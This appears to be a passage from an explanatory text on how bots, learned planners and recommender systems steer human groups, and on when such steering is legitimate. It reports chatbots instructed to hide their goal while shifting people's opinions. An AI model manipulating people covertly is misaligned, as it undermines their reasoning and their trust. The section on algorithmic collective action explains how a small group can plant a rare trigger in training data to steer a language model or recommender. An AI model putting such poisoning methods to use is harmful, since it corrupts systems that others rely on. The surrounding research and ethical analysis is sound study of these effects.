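A bot can also change other people's positions in a network. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, studied this in a *public-goods game*. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or defect by paying nothing. Everyone earns more if all cooperate, but defecting always saves a player money in that round.

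The experiment involved 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. Each round, a few randomly chosen people could make or break a link with another person after seeing whether that person had just cooperated. In most conditions each person also had a link to one bot. Some of these bots offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a link, which the person could decline. The table compares groups under each of the three ways of choosing these offers with groups that had no bots. Each row covers eight groups.

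| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Making or breaking links at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to people who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Breaking links to people who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated, or that copied their neighbour's last choice, made little difference when they did not offer to change links.

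A cooperator with four neighbours, two of whom also cooperate, pays 20 cents a round and receives 20. If the cooperator drops one defector, their profit rises from zero to 5 cents a round, and the defector earns 10 cents less. Breaking links to defectors thus makes cooperation more profitable and defection less so. Offering everyone new links to cooperators has the opposite effect, because it gives defectors more people to exploit.

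The rise in cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% compares the same eight groups at two times. A better measure of how much the bots steered the groups is the 43-point gap at the end between these groups and those without bots, where cooperation fell. But the bots made up half the participants and had about 31% of the links at the start, which is not a small share. The paper's figure of 11.8% is their share of all the links that could have existed. The bots also raised the share of pairs who could change a link each round from 5% to 16%.

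A second experiment, closer to the case of a few agents, put one bot with five links into each of eight groups of 16 people, so bots made up 6% of participants. When a neighbour had cooperated, the bot suggested that they drop a link to a defector or, if there was none, link to another cooperator. When a neighbour had defected, the bot moved its own link from that neighbour to a cooperator. Cooperation rose significantly over the rounds, and the bot drifted to the edge of the network as people began to sustain cooperation themselves. Cooperation had fallen in the all-human groups, but those groups came from the first experiment, so differences between the two sets of players could explain part of the contrast.

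### A planner that learned to be lenient

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) tried a similar game with 16 people and 15 rounds. They replaced the bots with a *social planner*, software that sees the whole network and recommends links to make or break. Participants could reject its recommendations. The planner had learned by trial and error with simulated players modelled on people's behaviour in earlier games.

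Averaged over all the conditions, 69.5% of people cooperated at the start. By the end, 42.8% cooperated when links never changed, 57.0% with random recommendations and 77.7% with the learned planner. Under a fixed rule modelled on the 2020 bots, which separated cooperators from defectors, cooperation fell to 61.2%. That is higher than in the fixed network, but it does not reproduce the rise that Shirado and Christakis found. Because the games differed in length and the rule did not copy the bots exactly, this is a partial failure to replicate, and it makes the 79.4% figure look less dependable.

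The learned planner almost always linked cooperators to one another and broke links between defectors. It also connected many defectors to cooperators early in the game, but later became more protective of the cooperators. Defectors ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperative. They still earned more on average than cooperators, so financial punishment cannot explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may have contributed.

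This seems to contradict the 2020 result that linking people to cooperators was harmful. The difference may be that those bots only added links, whereas the planner also removed them and limited how many neighbours defectors had. To check that leniency was responsible, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round, rising to 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, this rule worked about as well as the learned planner. Cooperation fell under another rule that produced a similar number of links regardless of who had cooperated.

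The planner is one program, but it could make recommendations to everyone. Its success is evidence of what control over a network's links can achieve, but gives little evidence of what one ordinary member of the group could do.

### When people know that a member is AI

Research on pairs suggests that an AI label should weaken a bot's influence. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) reviewed 162 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* and found that people behave less generously towards artificial agents than towards other people. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the partner knew they were bots. Two experiments from 2026 tested labels in groups and reached different results.

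*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment with groups of three people and one bot. The researchers told some groups that the bot was AI and others that it was human. In each of ten rounds, players divided 100 tokens between themselves and a common pot, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally among the four. Players saw only the group's total contribution. Among 236 participants, those told the bot was AI contributed 0.4 tokens less on average than those told it was human, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction.

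The bot's behaviour made no significant difference either, even though some bots gave everything and others nothing. People who barely react to what a bot does have little reason to react to its label, so the result doesn't show that labels are harmless when a bot does influence people. The main analysis also did not account for players in the same group influencing one another, which probably makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

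*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a clear penalty for players labelled as AI. In the game, three players had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI, but everyone was human and nobody knew their own label. The analysis covered 2,234 people, who kept the same partners for ten rounds.

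In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled as human. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI, who did not know they had that label, offered 3.2 and 2.6. Players labelled as AI took part in somewhat fewer deals (83.5% compared with 88.2%), but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over the ten rounds and was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate might therefore get a worse deal because of the label alone.

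Mutzner and colleagues think they got a null result partly because players could not tell who had contributed what. In the bargaining game, players could single out the "AI" and profit by offering it less. Players in the colour game could also see which neighbours were bots, but had nothing to gain by treating them badly. Labels may therefore matter most when people can identify the agent and gain at its expense. Researchers could test this by running the common-pot game with each member's contribution visible in half of the groups.

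## How one recommender system can steer a whole audience

A recommender system can influence everyone on a platform, much as the learned planner could influence everyone in the cooperation game. Researchers measure that influence by how much people's behaviour changes when the ranking changes, because the system's share of users or posts doesn't reflect it.

### How a feed ranks posts

A typical feed repeats the same loop:

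1. Software gathers *candidates*, the posts that a user might see. When Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in 2023, its engineers said that the system narrowed hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500 for each user.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate, for example by liking it or replying.
3. The software combines these predictions into one score per post and puts the highest scores first.
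4. The user reacts to some of the posts near the top and never reaches most of the others.
5. Those reactions become training data for the next version of the model.

In the third step, the company decides how much each reaction counts. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 1% chance of replying to it, while for an angry post the chances are 5% and 3%. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 2, the calm post scores 0.12 and the angry one 0.11. If a reply counts as 10, the scores are 0.20 and 0.35, so the angry post ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, and the company applies its choice to every user at once.

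The last two steps create feedback. People click on a post partly because it is at the top, and a model that treats every click as a sign of preference will rank that post highly again. Engineers can correct for a post's position, but they have no data on how users would react to posts that nobody saw. The people who make posts also respond to the ranking. If longer videos rank higher, they make longer videos, which changes what the system can recommend to every user.

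### Performative power

A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the behaviour that it predicts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by acting differently, for instance by ranking posts in a new way:

*P* = max over *f* in *F* of (1/*N*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))]

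*F* is the set of actions under consideration, *N* is the number of people, and the sum runs over all of them. *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, *z*_f(*u*) is what that person would do if the firm took action *f*, and dist is the distance between the two. E is the average over chance. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, because an infinite set of actions may have no maximum.)

Suppose a video site has four viewers and could replace its present ranking with ranking A or ranking B. The table shows how many minutes a day each viewer would spend watching political videos.

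| | Now | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Bo | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Cy | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Di | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Average size of change | – | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Change in the group's average | – | +2.5 | −2.5 |

If these are the only alternatives, the site's performative power is 12.5 minutes per viewer. Ranking B changes the group's average by only 2.5 minutes, because Ana watches more while Bo and Di watch less. A firm can therefore have a lot of performative power while barely changing the population's average behaviour. The measure also applies outside feeds. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses the example of a platform whose traffic forecasts change where people drive.

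The effect of any one ranking sets a minimum for performative power, which is useful because nobody can test every possible ranking. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per appearance, a rise of 21% on the second slot's average rate. To treat this as a minimum for the whole population, they must assume that the adverts one person sees do not affect what anyone else clicks. That assumption is reasonable for adverts, but much less so for political posts that people discuss with their friends.

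In the simplest version of the model, if two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any performative power at equilibrium, because anyone who dislikes one firm's demands can use the other. If a firm has no competitors, its power depends on how much better off people are with its service than without it, and is greatest if the firm can treat each person differently. Real social networks are seldom interchangeable, since someone who moves to another one usually leaves contacts behind.

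### Swapping two search results

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power on real search engines without help from the companies. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their everyday searches before the page appeared. Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

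When the extension swapped the first two ordinary results, the share of clicks going to Google's first choice fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third results lowered that share by 27 percentage points. In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks on average, so click data would have seemed to confirm any of these rankings. Quality still mattered, because Google's first choice did better in the top position than other results did.

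The researchers designed the test around a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its results while giving its own service a prominent box, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. On searches where such a box would normally appear, the combination of moving the first result down one place and adding the box and adverts cut that result's clicks by 66%. Only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from such searches, so the 66% figure is less certain than the others.

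The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. However, the Commission had found an effect of similar size in British data when a result dropped two places. It is less certain what would happen if a search engine made its results worse permanently, because users might learn to scroll further or use another search engine, and occasional random swaps would not reveal this. An experiment on Bing in the competition case had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality, which suggests that people do not accept every ranking.

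### How songs became hits

The search experiment measured how a ranking affects the person who sees it. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied what happens when people's choices also affect the ranking that others see. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song.

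Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the differences between worlds came from chance and people influencing one another. Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than when people chose independently. Success also became harder to predict. One song of middling quality came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but quality had little effect on how well the others did.

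In the paper's first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which is a very simple recommender system. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment. Part of that increase probably came from position alone, since people could reach the top songs more easily.

In 2008 Salganik and Watts reported a follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which they reversed the popularity figures so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. Most songs' false popularity became real as later visitors acted on it, so one program that controlled the ranking could make most songs succeed or fail. The very best songs recovered in the long run, however, and the false figures led people to download fewer songs overall.

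These results apply to a low-stakes choice between songs that nobody knew beforehand. People have stronger and longer-held views about politics, the subject of most experiments on social media feeds.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to test how removing the ranking algorithms from Facebook and Instagram feeds would affect users. They randomly assigned about 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram either to keep their usual feed or to see the newest posts first for three months.

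Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But the researchers detected no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on issues, or in *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. The samples were large, so this is evidence that the change they tested had little effect on these outcomes.

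Critics disputed how far the experiment's results apply to feed algorithms in general. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. This limits what the result implies for other periods, though it doesn't make the comparison wrong. Michael Wagner, who was appointed as the independent observer, described the project's independence as "by permission", because the researchers depended on Meta for access and for knowledge of how its systems worked.

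### Switching it on

The null result may also have occurred because an algorithm's effect can last after people stop using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this without X's cooperation in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About three quarters of the 4,965 US participants were already using the algorithm. The researchers paid each person to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, so some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

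The table compares people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. Figures are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
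| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the recommender on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching it on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If switching it off simply reversed this effect, opinion would have moved by −0.12, but the estimate was +0.02. The switching-off part of the experiment was also about three times as large, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

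Gauthier and colleagues favour an explanation that begins with what the algorithm showed people. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and a smaller share by news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). Some people who had switched the algorithm on then started following conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed because it shows posts from the accounts a person follows. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

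People already using the algorithm had probably made such choices long before the experiment, so they still followed the same accounts after it was switched off. This would also explain Meta's null result. But the researchers did not randomly assign people's initial feeds. Those who had chosen a chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. Adjusting for the measured differences did not remove the asymmetry.

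The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change in Democrats' views, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The experiment measured X's algorithm as it was in 2023, and the company could have changed it at any time without telling anyone. An algorithm that showed more liberal posts might have moved different people in the opposite direction.

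For comparison, the chatbot described earlier moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks of covert argument. The experiments covered different subjects, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a feed has an advantage because people see its political posts without having to bring up politics.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one part of X's algorithmic feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which looked for eight attitudes in political posts, including partisan hostility, distrust and support for undemocratic practices. The software counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

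The experiment ran during the 2024 US election campaign with 1,256 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. After three days with their ordinary feeds, they spent seven days in one of two parallel trials. In one trial, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100.

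| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in warmth (points) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. They did not test how long the effect lasted, so the study doesn't show that a week of gentler posts would reverse three years of rising polarization. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the final survey.

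Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so each result alone is fairly weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two trials changed exposure to hostile posts in opposite directions and feelings shifted accordingly in both. The effects were about the same size even though one trial changed exposure much more than the other. With intervals this wide, that could be chance, so the results don't establish that adding one hostile post has several times the effect of removing one.

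Neither trial significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. If that holds in larger samples, a platform could reduce hostile posts without losing much of its audience's attention. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few probably changed their answers to suit the researchers.

### Why the feed experiments disagree

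Guess and colleagues found no effect on opinions or polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions but not on polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues found one on polarization. Sample size cannot explain the pattern, because Guess and colleagues ran the largest experiment.

What the researchers changed explains more of the difference in results. Replacing an algorithm with a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, and their effects may cancel out. Facebook users in the chronological group saw less incivility, which might have made them less hostile, but also more political and untrustworthy posts, which might have made them more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues changed only posts they expected to polarize people, and in the trial that reduced these posts, they removed nearly all of them from view. X's ordinary algorithm probably never changes the amount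 of hostility that much, so it could leave polarization unchanged even though hostile posts do have an effect.

Some of the outcomes also change more easily than others. People have usually held their party loyalty for years, whereas many had only recently formed a view on the investigations into Trump. A null result for partisanship is therefore weak evidence about opinions on recent news. It also matters whether an experiment switches the algorithm on or off. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about followed accounts, any experiment that only switches it off will miss effects that have already taken hold.

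All three experiments measured what happens when one person's feed changes while nearly everybody else's stays the same. Even the Facebook sample was well under 0.1% of the platform's US users. A participant's friends still used the ordinary algorithm, posted in response to it and talked about what it had shown them. In Music Lab, by contrast, everyone in a world saw the same ranking and influenced what the others saw. This may be part of why its effects were larger, along with people having no prior opinion of the songs.

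### When one person's treatment affects another

Experimenters call it interference when treating one person affects people who were not treated. Suppose a platform adds local news to users' feeds and counts each person's weekly conversations about it. A person has 2 extra conversations if their own feed changes. They also have 8 times the share of all users whose feeds have changed in extra conversations, because people with the new feed bring up the news with everyone else.

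| Share of users with the new feed | Extra conversations, new feed | Extra conversations, old feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | – |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | – | – |

In an ordinary experiment that gives half the users the new feed, that half has 6 extra conversations and the control group has 4, so the measured effect is 2. Giving the feed to everyone would produce 10. The estimate is four fifths too low because the feed also changed the control group's behaviour, and adding more users would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. An experiment on a thousand people among millions would also give an estimate of 2, because almost none of the users would have the new feed.

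Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose 100 musicians share 10,000 plays a week equally, and a platform promotes half of them. If the promoted musicians then get 150 plays each and the others get 50, promotion appears to add 100 plays. But promoting all of them would leave each with the original 100, because listeners still have only 10,000 plays to give.

One remedy is to randomise whole communities, such as towns or groups of friends. If nobody in the local news example talked to people in other towns, towns with the new feed would have 10 extra conversations per person and the rest would have none, which is the correct difference. Suppose that a fifth of the people each user hears from are spread across the country, where half of all towns have the new feed. The treated towns would then have 9.2 extra conversations per person and the others 0.8, a difference of 8.4,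 which is still far closer to 10 than the user-level result. The main drawback is that a country has far fewer towns than users, so ordinary differences between towns can hide a small effect.

Researchers can also give the new feed to different shares of users in different communities. In the table, people with the old feed have 0.8 extra conversations when 10% of users have the new one and 7.2 when 90% do. The difference between these two figures shows the effect of other users' feeds, which a single experiment at 50% cannot separate from everything else that affects conversation. Researchers can extend the trend to 100% to estimate the effect of a full rollout. Some responses have a threshold, as conventions often do, and the estimate will be wrong if the threshold lies outside the range of shares tested.

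A third design switches everybody between the old and new feeds over time, as Google did with whole cities when it tested rerouting. This works if behaviour adjusts quickly. But suppose conversations move only halfway towards their new level each week. If the platform alternates weekly, the count settles at 6.7 after each week with the new feed and 3.3 after each week with the old one, so the measured difference is only 3.3 instead of the full 10. Switching every four weeks raises the measured difference to 8.8 but leaves fewer periods to compare within a year.

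Slow adjustment is a particular problem for political feeds. If people keep following the accounts that an algorithm introduced them to, it still influences them while it is off, and an experiment that alternates between feeds would show almost no difference between them. Randomising communities that have not yet used the algorithm would avoid this, but an established platform may have none left. Music Lab could do it because its worlds were new, but it had only eight of them, so it was much better suited to revealing unpredictability than to measuring an average effect.

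### When a few users steer the algorithm

Users can also influence the platform through the same loop, because their behaviour is its training data. One person contributes too little data to have much effect, but an organised group can agree to change its data in the same way. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) mentions social media users who share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the algorithm does not count the shares as interest in the originals.

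The paper analyses how large such a group has to be. Suppose a freelancing site uses software to label résumés with skills, and a group wants it to label any résumé containing a certain rare symbol as a programmer's. Members add the symbol to their own résumés and make sure that the training data labels those résumés as programmers'. The software learns from all the résumés, but what it learns about the symbol depends only on those that contain it. If one in 1,000 résumés comes from the group and one in 10,000 of the others has the symbol, then among résumés with the symbol, the group's outnumber the rest by about ten to one.

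For software that learns perfectly from its data, the share *a* that guarantees a success rate *S* is at most

*a* = *dq* ÷ (1 − *S* + *dq*)

Here *q* is the fraction of ordinary résumés that would contain the signal anyway, and *d*, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those résumés point to a different label. In the worst case, where *d* is 1, the group needs about 0.1% of the population to reach a 90% success rate if one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the signal, and about 9% if one in 100 does. This critical mass can be far below the 25% in Centola's experiment because the group can choose a signal that almost nobody else uses, whereas a new name for a face has to replace one that everybody uses.

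They tested the theory by training a language model more than 2,000 times on almost 30,000 real résumés. Changing fewer than 100 résumés, about 0.3%, was enough to steer the model almost every time. When members could alter their résumés but not the labels, they needed to change a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to steer because they learned the rare signal more reliably.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) applied the idea to music in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*. In their simulations, fans added one new song to their existing playlists, hoping that the software would recommend it to other listeners. The researchers measured *amplification*, which is the share of other playlists for which the software recommended the song divided by the share of playlists that the fans had changed. Amplification resembles leverage but uses the absolute change, because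 a new song starts with no recommendations.

The result depended mostly on where the fans put the song in their playlists. The software recommends only a short list of songs to follow any given music, so a song that just misses the list isn't recommended at all. Adding the song at the same position in every playlist spread the fans' effort too thinly and achieved very little. One successful strategy was to put it directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that unpopular song, so a single playlist where the fans' song follows it can be enough to get the fans' song onto the list.

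Using as few as 60 playlists, fans got a song recommended to a share of listeners up to 25 times as large as their share of playlists. At that rate, using 0.01% of playlists would get the song recommended to 0.25% of listeners, or one in 400. The song received up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Other artists lost little, because the lost recommendations were spread across many different songs.

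Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used recommendation software that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, trained on a million Spotify playlists. Neither their test nor the résumé experiment ran on a live service. Both show that a small group can change what software predicts or recommends, but not that listeners would play the song or that employers would hire the freelancers. A company might also notice dozens of accounts making the same unusual change and remove them from its training data, especially since saboteurs can use similar methods.

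*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) studies groups that pool their members' data to work out which strategy will succeed, and concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to them. Organising people may be a bigger obstacle than a platform's size. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note that real campaigns usually consist of several groups with different sizes and methods, while most of the theory assumes only one. They derive limits on what each group can achieve when it knows only part of what the others are doing. For instance, two groups of fans who put different songs after the same rare track would compete for the same few recommendations.

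## When steering a population is legitimate

Shirado and Christakis did not tell players that some of their partners were bots, and a driver behind a wave-damping car usually has no idea that it is affecting anyone. Whether such steering is acceptable depends on more than whether it works. A simple argument in its favour has three premises:

1. The outcome improves for the group.
2. Nobody loses an option.
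3. People already accept comparable steering, such as speed limits and traffic signals.

By this argument, whoever controls the agents may use them without asking each person. This is persuasive for a car that smooths traffic, because nobody could ask every driver who might end up behind it, and if one refusal could stop it, everyone else would be stuck in stop-and-go traffic. The premises are much more doubtful when the agents are bots or feeds, and even on the road they leave out some people's losses.

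### Who chooses the goal, and who pays

Steering can improve the average outcome while leaving some people worse off. In the second two-road network, the best possible rerouting shortened the average trip slightly, but the rerouted drivers' trips became 17% longer than before and 40% longer than everyone else's.

Defenders can reply that the winners could compensate the losers. Each of the other drivers saves 0.125. If each gave up 0.075, that would cover the rerouted drivers' loss and still leave the others 0.05 better off. Taking turns would also work, since a driver who took the slow road on three mornings in eight would average about 0.72, compared with 0.75 originally. But somebody has to arrange the payments or the turns, and a robotaxi company that sends the same passengers the long way every morning has done neither.

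People may also disagree about what counts as an improvement. In one simulation, smoothing traffic saved fuel but let 5% fewer vehicles through, which is a bad trade-off for someone late for work. The engineers made that choice for everyone on the road when they decided how to score the controller.

People who share a goal may still not want to make the sacrifice it requires. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports surveys of US residents about automated cars that must kill either their passenger or pedestrians. In one survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to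 own, but only 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

Participants also opposed making such cars compulsory. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 out of 100 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could therefore increase deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. For example, if automated cars prevented 900 of a country's 1,000 road deaths a year and the rule saved five more people a year, a one-month delay would lead to 75 additional deaths. The rule would take 15 years to save that many people.

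Respondents were paid 25 cents to answer hypothetical questions about a rare situation when public debate on the subject had barely begun, so the figures are a poor forecast of what people would buy now. They are better evidence that people can approve of a goal without consenting to the burden it would place on them. If most people in a poll favour smoother traffic or calmer feeds, that may be partly because they expect somebody else to bear the burden.

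### Keeping every option open

Wave-damping cars, noisy bots and feed rankings don't take away any of people's options, but a person can be wronged without losing options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

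Influence is the broadest category and includes giving someone a good argument. A *nudge*, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word, is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative, partly because they disagree about what manipulation is.

A platform has no neutral way to rank posts, since some post has to come first and even a newest-first feed favours people who post often. Defenders of nudging make the same point about shelves, where something has to go at eye level. But this doesn't make every ranking equally acceptable, so the platform still has to justify the one it picks. In the encyclopedia entry's counterexample, a man is on a packed underground train where passengers can't help bumping into one another. The crowding doesn't excuse him if he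 takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily detect. Their *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. Critics of the definition note that people commonly call nagging and peer pressure manipulative, though both are obvious to the target. The definition also covers some influence that it would be odd to call manipulation. For example, a wave-damping car has a hidden influence on the driver behind it, but that driver is responding sensibly to a real gap.

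Another group of definitions fits both cases better. Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, for instance, tie manipulation to making people respond worse to the reasons they have. Smoothing traffic doesn't do this, but Sarao's spoofing did, because his orders could mislead other traders only if those traders took the orders for genuine offers. A swarm of bots that fakes a majority would also do this, since it gives people a false reason to conform. Philosophers still dispute which reasons should count, so this approach leaves many borderline cases open.

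One practical check is to tell people how they are being influenced and measure how much of the effect remains. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested this with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot instructed to hide its goal. The chatbot shifted views by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with a label identifying it as AI, and 6.3 when people also saw its purpose and instructions. The label made no difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. About half of the effect depended on people not knowing the purpose, though some who saw the disclosure may have overreacted and discounted sound arguments.

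Disclosing that an agent is AI can weaken its effect less when the agent isn't trying to persuade people. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that groups with an AI moderator produced more distinct arguments even when participants knew the moderator was AI. However, participants in those groups felt they had less opportunity to take part, a drawback that counting arguments would not measure.

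### Power that nobody can check

Disclosure does not answer an objection from the republican tradition in political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans in this tradition held that people who live under a master are not free, even if the master is kind and protects them. The modern version, closely associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, treats political liberty as independence from arbitrary power.

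Suppose a platform announces that it demotes hostile posts, and its users are glad. If the company could start demoting criticism of itself and nobody could stop it, its users depend on its goodwill. On Pettit's view, that dependence already makes them less free, however well the company behaves.

Someone who judges only by results would reply that an unused power harms nobody, so only the chance of misuse matters. In practice both views usually recommend the same safeguards, because unchecked power is easier to misuse. They disagree about a company that everyone rightly trusts, because only the republican still insists on a check. The republican objection is stronger when the power is greater. The owner of one wave-damping car has almost no control over other drivers, whereas a company that can change the software in a million cars overnight has a great deal, even if every car currently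 drives well.

### Why a speed limit is different

A speed limit restricts people more than a wave-damping car does, because drivers who ignore the limit risk a fine. Defenders of steering can therefore argue that anyone who accepts speed limits has no grounds for rejecting wave-damping cars.

People accept speed limits partly because of how governments set them. An authority that answers to voters chooses the limit and posts it on a sign. Drivers can campaign to change it or dispute a fine in court. People affected by a ranking or a vehicle controller usually can't do anything similar, and may not know there is anything to dispute.

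Traffic signals are a better example for the defenders. Few drivers know how their city times its lights or who decides, so acceptance evidently doesn't require everyone to understand the details. It does seem to require that somebody could find out and object. People accept traffic lights in general, but they would not accept a mayor secretly having them timed to speed up the mayor's own commute. A company can meet part of this standard by publishing its goals and hearing complaints, but it can't easily acquire the authority that a public body gets from elections.

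### Four kinds of agent compared

The table applies the same criteria to four kinds of agent.

| Agent | Goal | Who bears the cost | Disclosure | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that smooths traffic | Less fuel use and braking | Drivers who want to go faster, and others if fewer cars get through | Usually none to the drivers behind | Change lanes |
| Bot that unsticks a group | A solution the members already want | Neighbours who face extra clashes for a while | None in the main experiment | Leave the group |
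| Feed that demotes hostile posts | Less hostility between political parties | People whose posts lose readers | Up to the platform | Use another feed if there is one, or leave and lose contacts |
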